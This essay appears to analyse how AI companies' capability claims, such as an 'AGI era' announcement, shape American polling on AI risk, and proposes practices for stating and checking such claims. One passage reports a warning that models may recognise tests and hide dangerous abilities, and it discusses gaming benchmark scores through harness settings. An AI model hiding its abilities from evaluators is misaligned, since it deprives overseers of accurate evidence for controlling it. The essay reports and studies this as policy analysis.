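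That does not settle whether the research should stop. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing down, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic are years ahead of rivals in finding weaknesses, a pause gives engineers time to replace vulnerable systems. If they are only months ahead, a pause mostly leaves defenders knowing less, because organisations usually take years to replace their cryptography. The agency also has mixed interests, since it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness can help it break in.

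## How capability claims affect public perception of AI risk

American officials reacted to Anthropic's claims about Mythos within weeks, but the public's overall view of AI hardly changed in the months that followed. Most Americans were worried about AI before the announcement and were still worried afterwards.

### What Americans thought in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys from 2026, all with random samples. Every survey found more people negative about AI than positive, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

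Pollsters asked about more specific worries in September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

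Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity. However, respondents could say they were somewhat concerned even if they considered such an event very unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it has stayed near half since. The spread of ChatGPT, the news coverage of it and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction all came during that rise, so the surveys cannot separate their effects.

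### Before and after the announcements

Two organisations asked the same questions before and after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. One of them, Quinnipiac, asked again after the AGI claim of 3 September.

| Question | Before | After | Announcements in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Mythos and AGI |
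| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) | Mythos |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65.4% | 67.9% | Mythos |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 48.9% | 60.6% | Mythos |

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the better of the two for detecting change, because 1,241 of its 1,320 summer respondents had also answered in the spring. Only the change on data centres was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country runs from a fall of 7.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so a large increase in pessimism after the Mythos announcement is unlikely. The announcement may not have reached many people who were not already following AI, since the share who had heard at least a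 moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer.

Quinnipiac's figures also indicate that the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI probably rose by no more than about two points. This assumes that its September sample was about as large as the 1,397 people it interviewed in March, which would make the margin of error on the change roughly four points.

These surveys are months apart, and much else happened in between. A warning could have increased worry while a useful new product reduced it. The questions are also broad, so someone who became more afraid of AI hacking in April could have answered all of them as before. Neither organisation asked the same people the same question in late August and again a week or two after the launch, which would have given stronger evidence on the AGI claim.

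Other polls show larger changes. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest shift among young adults. It interviewed people in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, but its previous survey was a year earlier. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll two weeks after the AGI claim, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

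Wording can create or hide a trend. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers about speed. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, which would make the two polls show a fall of 11 points. Similar questions from YouGov (2026) gave 71% in early May and, judging from the breakdown by party, about 65% three weeks later.

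Averages can also hide growing differences between groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups could hear the same claims from executives and scientists, so those claims alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may have reassured conservatives, or made liberals more anxious about who was in charge of it.

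### Claims that AI is capable and claims that it is dangerous

Claims about what AI can do, such as "AGI has arrived", could affect risk perception differently from warnings about harm, such as "AI could cause human extinction". Suppose people estimate the risk by multiplying the probability that AI will become very capable by the probability that it would then do great harm. A capability claim should mainly affect the first probability, and a warning the second.

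In a hypothetical example, someone sees a 50% chance that AI will become very capable and a 20% chance that it would be harmful if it did, for an overall risk of 10%. A convincing capability claim that raises the first estimate to 80% increases their estimate of the overall risk to 16%, while a convincing warning that raises the second to 40% increases it to 20%. If they were already 95% sure that AI would become very capable, the capability claim could raise their estimate of the overall risk only from 19% to 20%. Someone who thinks capable AI would be harmless should not become more afraid in response to a capability claim, and may become more hopeful.

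The AGI claim could therefore have had little effect on worry even if people believed it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, before either Mythos or Astra came out, a slight majority already thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Few surveys can be used to check this explanation. Our World in Data, the research website that published Roser's comparison, notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare. It names a YouGov series on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, one of the few repeated questions about ability rather than harm.

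Most experiments on messages about AI test warnings, and a few test claims about benefits. None of those described below told people that a system had reached a stated level of ability. They show that a short message can change what people say about AI risk, but an AGI claim might have a different effect, or even the opposite one. It could increase optimism among people who expect capable AI to cure diseases and fear among people who expect it to take their jobs.

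### Experiments with warnings and reassurance

Some researchers and activists worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased hiring software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered three experiments with 10,800 participants, publishing their analysis plans before seeing the results. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more.

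This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which assumes people have a fixed amount of worry. It does not settle whether extinction warnings distract newspapers or legislators, who have limited space and time.

The tone of a warning also affects how people respond to it. In a study of 1,200 Americans, some participants read about catastrophic AI risk in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. Compared with a control group, all three versions increased both perceived risk and support for regulation. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. But the hopeful version increased support for regulation in general the most, partly because it also made people think that regulation would work.

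Longer arguments can change people's views more, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

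Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered them.

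This audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting average was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker just after a talk, even in an anonymous survey. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. The result suggests that newcomers are open to persuasion, but it cannot show how a typical American would react to the talk or whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

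*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments that tested messages saying scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. As in the gateway belief model, these effects were indirect. The messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, while the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they do.

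Kahan objected that the later links in the climate studies are only correlations, and the same objection applies here. The experiments also covered uses of AI that few people would oppose. Experts disagree much more about whether AI has reached human level or could cause extinction, so no one could honestly tell people that there is an expert consensus on those questions.

### Why concern may not become political demand

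People can tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Politicians have little reason to act on an opinion that changes few votes, and companies and officials tend to decide such issues.

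Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public over AI risks but think warnings about extinction are the wrong way to do it. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine rapidly accelerating progress or a disaster unlike any they have experienced. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

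In October 2025, the researchers looked for better messages by testing 18, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test shows that most people find job losses a more compelling subject than extinction, but a theme can come last in a ranking and still be persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines increased concern, and the study of fearful and hopeful appeals found that these appeals increased support for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. They measured which messages people preferred,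 not who then signed a petition or called a representative. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics.

Voters who want action may not know whom to ask. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development of AI but split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. About two-thirds told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. People who expect regulation to fail have less reason to campaign for it, which may be why the hopeful appeal worked well.

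By autumn 2026, there was more evidence of political demand for AI safety measures. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. These polls asked about AI by itself, so they show what people would like. A question that made respondents choose between AI and issues such as health care or inflation would be a better guide to how they vote.

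The best evidence that AI can become a political issue comes from data centres. Between spring and summer, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that tangible harms mobilise people, since people can see a data centre from the road and may blame it for their electricity bill.

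Growing opposition to data centres is weak evidence that capability claims affect public perception of AI risk. Opposition rose while expectations about AI's effect on the country did not get worse, so fear of more powerful models was probably not the main cause. People campaigning against a data centre also want something different from people campaigning for safety tests, since a council can refuse planning permission without affecting how a company evaluates its next model.

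### Confession or advertising

When a company warns that its own product is dangerous, listeners have to guess whether they are hearing a confession or an advertisement.

How much a company's warning about its product should persuade people depends on how likely the company would be to issue it if the product were harmless. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 80% of the time for a dangerous model and only 10% of the time for a harmless one, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by eight and should raise the listener's estimate to 67%. If warnings are good publicity and the company would issue one 60% of the time even for a harmless model, the warning should raise the estimate only to 25%.

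Most Americans have a low opinion of the people giving these warnings. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In May, large majorities told CBS News that these companies were encouraging AI use to gain power and to replace workers.

Yet many Americans share the fears these leaders express. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll, taken after warnings from industry figures, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same week as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings. A single poll cannot show this, because people may have got the idea from scientists, films or their own use of AI. Distrust of AI leaders could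 even increase the fear, since a powerful technology is more alarming when people one doesn't trust control it.

People who distrust an AI company may ignore its warnings, but they also have a reason to want it regulated. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, Americans who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions, while those who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more supportive. These are correlations, so they do not show what would happen if a company lost or gained the public's trust.

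Separating the speaker's effect from the message's requires an experiment that attributes the same warning to different sources. In April 2026, Zhang (2026) showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post was attributed to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Participants then rated the post's credibility and their own fear of AI.

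Zhang published the raw data in June without results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment would reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Its findings might not apply to the United States, where people may trust companies and governments to different degrees. The posts also described risks, so OpenAI could not learn from even a clear result whether the public takes "Welcome to the AGI era" as news, a threat or a sales pitch.

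## What the older cases imply for claims about AI capability

People could judge claims about AI more easily if the speakers followed rules for making them. The case for borrowing such rules from climate science, public health and nutrition is an argument from analogy:

1. Authoritative statements in those fields changed what governments, doctors or families did.
2. Some of the statements were wrong or had little support, and following or withdrawing them did harm.
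3. Claims about what AI can do resemble those statements.
4. So people who make claims about AI should follow the practices that would have reduced the harm.

The first premise is true of only some statements. Doctors hardly changed their practice after the NIH conferences, and the AGI claim led to no law, whereas the endangerment finding required the EPA to regulate cars. But speakers can't always predict which of their statements will matter. The second premise holds, since the advice to avoid peanuts probably caused some allergies.

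The argument also assumes that better practices would have helped, which is not always true. The American government, for example, kept its cholesterol limit despite regular reviews. A practice is therefore worth borrowing only if it would plausibly have helped in an actual case.

### How far AI claims resemble the others

The table tests the third premise by comparing typical claims in the four fields.

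| | Climate | Pandemics | Nutrition | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the speaker | Scientists, though governments approve the summary | Agencies that answer to governments | Medical societies and government committees | Usually the company that sells the model |
| Access to the evidence | Mostly public | Patchy at first | Published studies, often observational | The developer sees it first and chooses what to publish |
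| Agreement on definitions | Broad | Disputes over "pandemic" and "airborne" | Broad for nutrients | None on AGI, more on particular tests |
| Speed at which the facts change | Decades | Days or weeks | Slow, and studies take years | Months |
| Cost of a false alarm | Money spent sooner than necessary | Closed schools, unused vaccine, side effects | Needless avoidance, which can do harm itself | Delayed products and misdirected rules |
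| Cost of false reassurance | Damage that is hard to reverse | Deaths within weeks | Disease years later | Attacks on unprepared systems, possibly much worse |

Claims about AI are most like claims about pandemics, because the facts change quickly, people argue about what the key word means, and mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. AI differs most from the other fields in who makes the claims and who holds the evidence. The United Nations panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. This strengthens the case for discipline, because a company assessing its own product needs more of it than a panel of outside scientists.

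Tobacco companies also judged their own product, but they had an obvious reason to deny that it was harmful, so people could ignore their denials and believe any admission. AI companies announce abilities that alarm some people and attract others, so it is harder to know how to discount their claims. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model reached the "critical" level for hacking and also gives its price, $10 per million input tokens.

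The speed of change in AI is a reason not to copy the older fields too closely. An IPCC finding usually has to last several years, until the next assessment, whereas a finding about an AI model may be out of date within months. An IPCC-style process would finish assessing a model after most users had moved to a newer one, so people who make claims about AI capability need practices they can follow in days.

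### Six practices and the case against each

Claims about AI capability should name the model, the test and the date of the test. In 1966, research administrators complained that the ALPAC committee had judged the Air Force's translation system on output that was at least two years old. Readers who know the date can at least ask whether the system has changed since.

However, exact figures can make a misleading claim look solid. OpenAI's launch announcement named the model and the test, ARC-AGI-3, and gave a score of 99.9%, but disclosed only in a footnote that OpenAI had used its own harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the test's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two more settings switched on. Published figures can also change. Constantin reports that the launch page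 first gave Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. Companies should therefore publish the settings next to the score, and they should explain any revision, as Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI has proposed.

The 2020 advice on masks is a good reason to separate findings from recommendations. If the US surgeon general had said that nurses needed masks more than the public did, and that nobody knew how well masks worked for the public, he could have changed the advice later without contradicting himself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) makes no policy recommendations. By contrast, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes the dangers of AI and also calls on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets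 on safety. A reader who finds that figure arbitrary may trust the rest of the paper less.

But officials may not act on a finding that comes without advice, and the experts who understand a danger best often have useful ideas about reducing it. Experts can still publish both, as long as readers can accept the finding while rejecting the advice.

In 1976, the CDC's director called a pandemic "a strong possibility", although most of his advisers privately thought it unlikely. Graded levels of confidence would have made it harder to describe the risk that way. OpenAI did better with Astra, writing in August that it could not rule out critical hacking ability and in September that the model met the threshold. But its "high" and "critical" levels grade only what a model can do and don't show how sure the company is. The IPCC rates its confidence separately, and METR gives a range with its estimates.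 For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR put the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes.

Numerical estimates are less useful for dangers that nobody has seen before, because they may be little more than hunches. But a speaker who gives a hunch as a range can later narrow or shift it, while it is hard to say what would show that "a strong possibility" was wrong.

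Publishing dissent would have helped with the IPCC's 2007 sea level projections, because scientists who feared faster melting could have put a higher figure beside the official range. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want the UN panel to set out competing views and explain how much agreement it counts as consensus. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

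Companies could use dissent to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Readers can resist this better if they know how many experts hold the minority view, what evidence they have and who pays them. The UN panel's report did not list its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts declarations of interests in a searchable database, the WHO discloses them before meetings, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel's founding document did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

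Speakers should also say in advance what would make them withdraw a claim. Federal dietary advisers kept the 300-milligram cholesterol limit for 16 years after a large study found no link between eggs and heart disease. If they had said what kind of result would make them drop the limit, critics could have held them to it. ARC Prize did something similar when it announced, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. When Astra later got such a score, nobody could fairly accuse ARC Prize of changing its standard in response.

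Speakers cannot foresee all the evidence that will matter, though. ARC Prize, for example, wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people. Speakers should therefore be free to add conditions later, provided they announce the change. A company might also choose a condition that will never be met, so outsiders should ask whether the original conditions were realistic.

Finally, someone other than the seller should make the claim, or at least check it. The Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking was hard to dismiss partly because tobacco companies had been able to object to candidates for the committee that wrote it. Britain's AI Security Institute provided a similar outside check when it tested Mythos.

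Outside testers of AI are often only partly independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account. There are also too few testers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements may appear some time after a model's release or not at all. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

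Waiting for an outsider could also delay an urgent warning. OpenAI announced its August concern about Astra the day after forming it, faster than any outside review could have been. Companies should be able to issue warnings immediately, but an outsider should decide whether they were justified.

### Rules that tighten or relax at a milestone

Bengio and colleagues propose policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Requirements become strict if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could still agree on such a rule, and legislators could settle the terms before any particular company's product was at stake. But capability claims would then have direct legal consequences, so companies would have much more reason to dispute or manipulate the measurements.

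Existing laws contain parts of this idea. The EU automatically presumes that some models have high-impact capabilities, but it bases this on computing power. California requires large developers to follow capability thresholds that they wrote themselves. OpenAI's framework has worked like a private milestone rule. When the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. But OpenAI itself defined the critical level, ran the tests and later decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

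Even an honest measurement may not show clearly whether a model has passed a milestone. Suppose a rule applied to models with a time horizon of at least four hours (240 minutes). METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 75 to 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162. If the rule used the top of the range, it would cover the model immediately. If it used the best estimate, time horizons would first have to grow by a factor of about 1.5, which would take about two months at METR's later rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If it used the bottom of the range, they would have to grow by a factor of 3.2, which would take about six months. Unless the legislature chose among these in advance, the company and the regulator would argue about it in court.

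A company facing expensive duties would also want a low score on the official test, even while it advertised a high one. If the rule applied at a score of 25% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have escaped it with the official harness but not with the two extra settings. The United Nations panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could hide dangerous abilities, either on a developer's instructions or by their own choice.

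Regulators could counter this by using the highest score that anyone obtains with settings available to customers. But then a model could cross the line after its release without changing. According to Constantin, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level when it used a harness that Nvidia built. Lawmakers would have to decide whether Anthropic, which made the model, or Nvidia, which made the harness, then had to add safeguards.

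It is harder to relax a rule automatically than to tighten one. Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins because tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model's success on a single test can therefore justify tightening a rule, but a low score is weak grounds for relaxing it. Evidence that defences had improved would be better grounds, for example if software makers had fixed the kinds of flaws a model could exploit.

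Bengio and colleagues also argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. This is convincing for precautions that impose little burden, but less so for a ban on releasing a model. A lower probability of harm is enough to justify a less burdensome precaution, as with the decision to issue a warning. A disputed score could therefore trigger an independent retest and tighter security, and only a confirmed score would block a release. This rule would be more predictable than the government's 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which Tucker and colleagues criticise as a matter of executive discretion. It would also be less flexible, since officials with discretion can respond to a danger that no milestone covers.

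### Rewriting "we are in the AGI era"

Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as quoted by Siegler. Regulators can't check whether that feeling is reasonable. The most-cited evidence for the claim, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, is easier to check, but it shows that the model is good at puzzles, which gives regulators nothing to act on.

A claim that a regulator can act on has to describe an ability that affects the regulator's work, such as hacking. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers to an older hacking test, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The flaws had become public between June and August 2026. OpenAI could have used this test to write:

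> GPT-6 Astra can turn some newly disclosed flaws in V8 into working attacks. In results published on 3 September 2026, it scored 39.0% on 20 serious flaws disclosed since June, with settings that ordinary customers do not get. OpenAI designed and ran the test. We are very confident that Astra can do this, but not that it would do as well on other software. We will withdraw the claim if an independent tester, using the same model and settings, turns fewer than 3 of 20 newer flaws into working attacks.

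The test results are real, but the statement of confidence and the condition for withdrawal are invented. The condition would separate a true claim from a false one fairly well. If the flaws are equally difficult and the attempts are independent, a model with Astra's claimed 39% success rate would succeed on fewer than 3 out of 20 only about 0.5% of the time. A model with a 5.5% success rate, the score OpenAI first published for GPT-5.6 Sol, would fall short about 91% of the time. OpenAI later changed Sol's score to 11.5%, using a level of reasoning effort it does not sell, which is another reason to state the settings.

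A cybersecurity agency could repeat OpenAI's test and then decide separately whether to require hospitals and banks to install browser updates within, say, two days. The right deadline depends partly on how often hurried updates break other software, which the test did not measure.

Brockman could fairly object that AGI means broad ability, most of which a single hacking test doesn't measure. But an employment ministry could not act on "the AGI era" either. To apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, the ministry would need a list of occupations and, for each one, a comparison of Astra's work with the work of people paid to do it.
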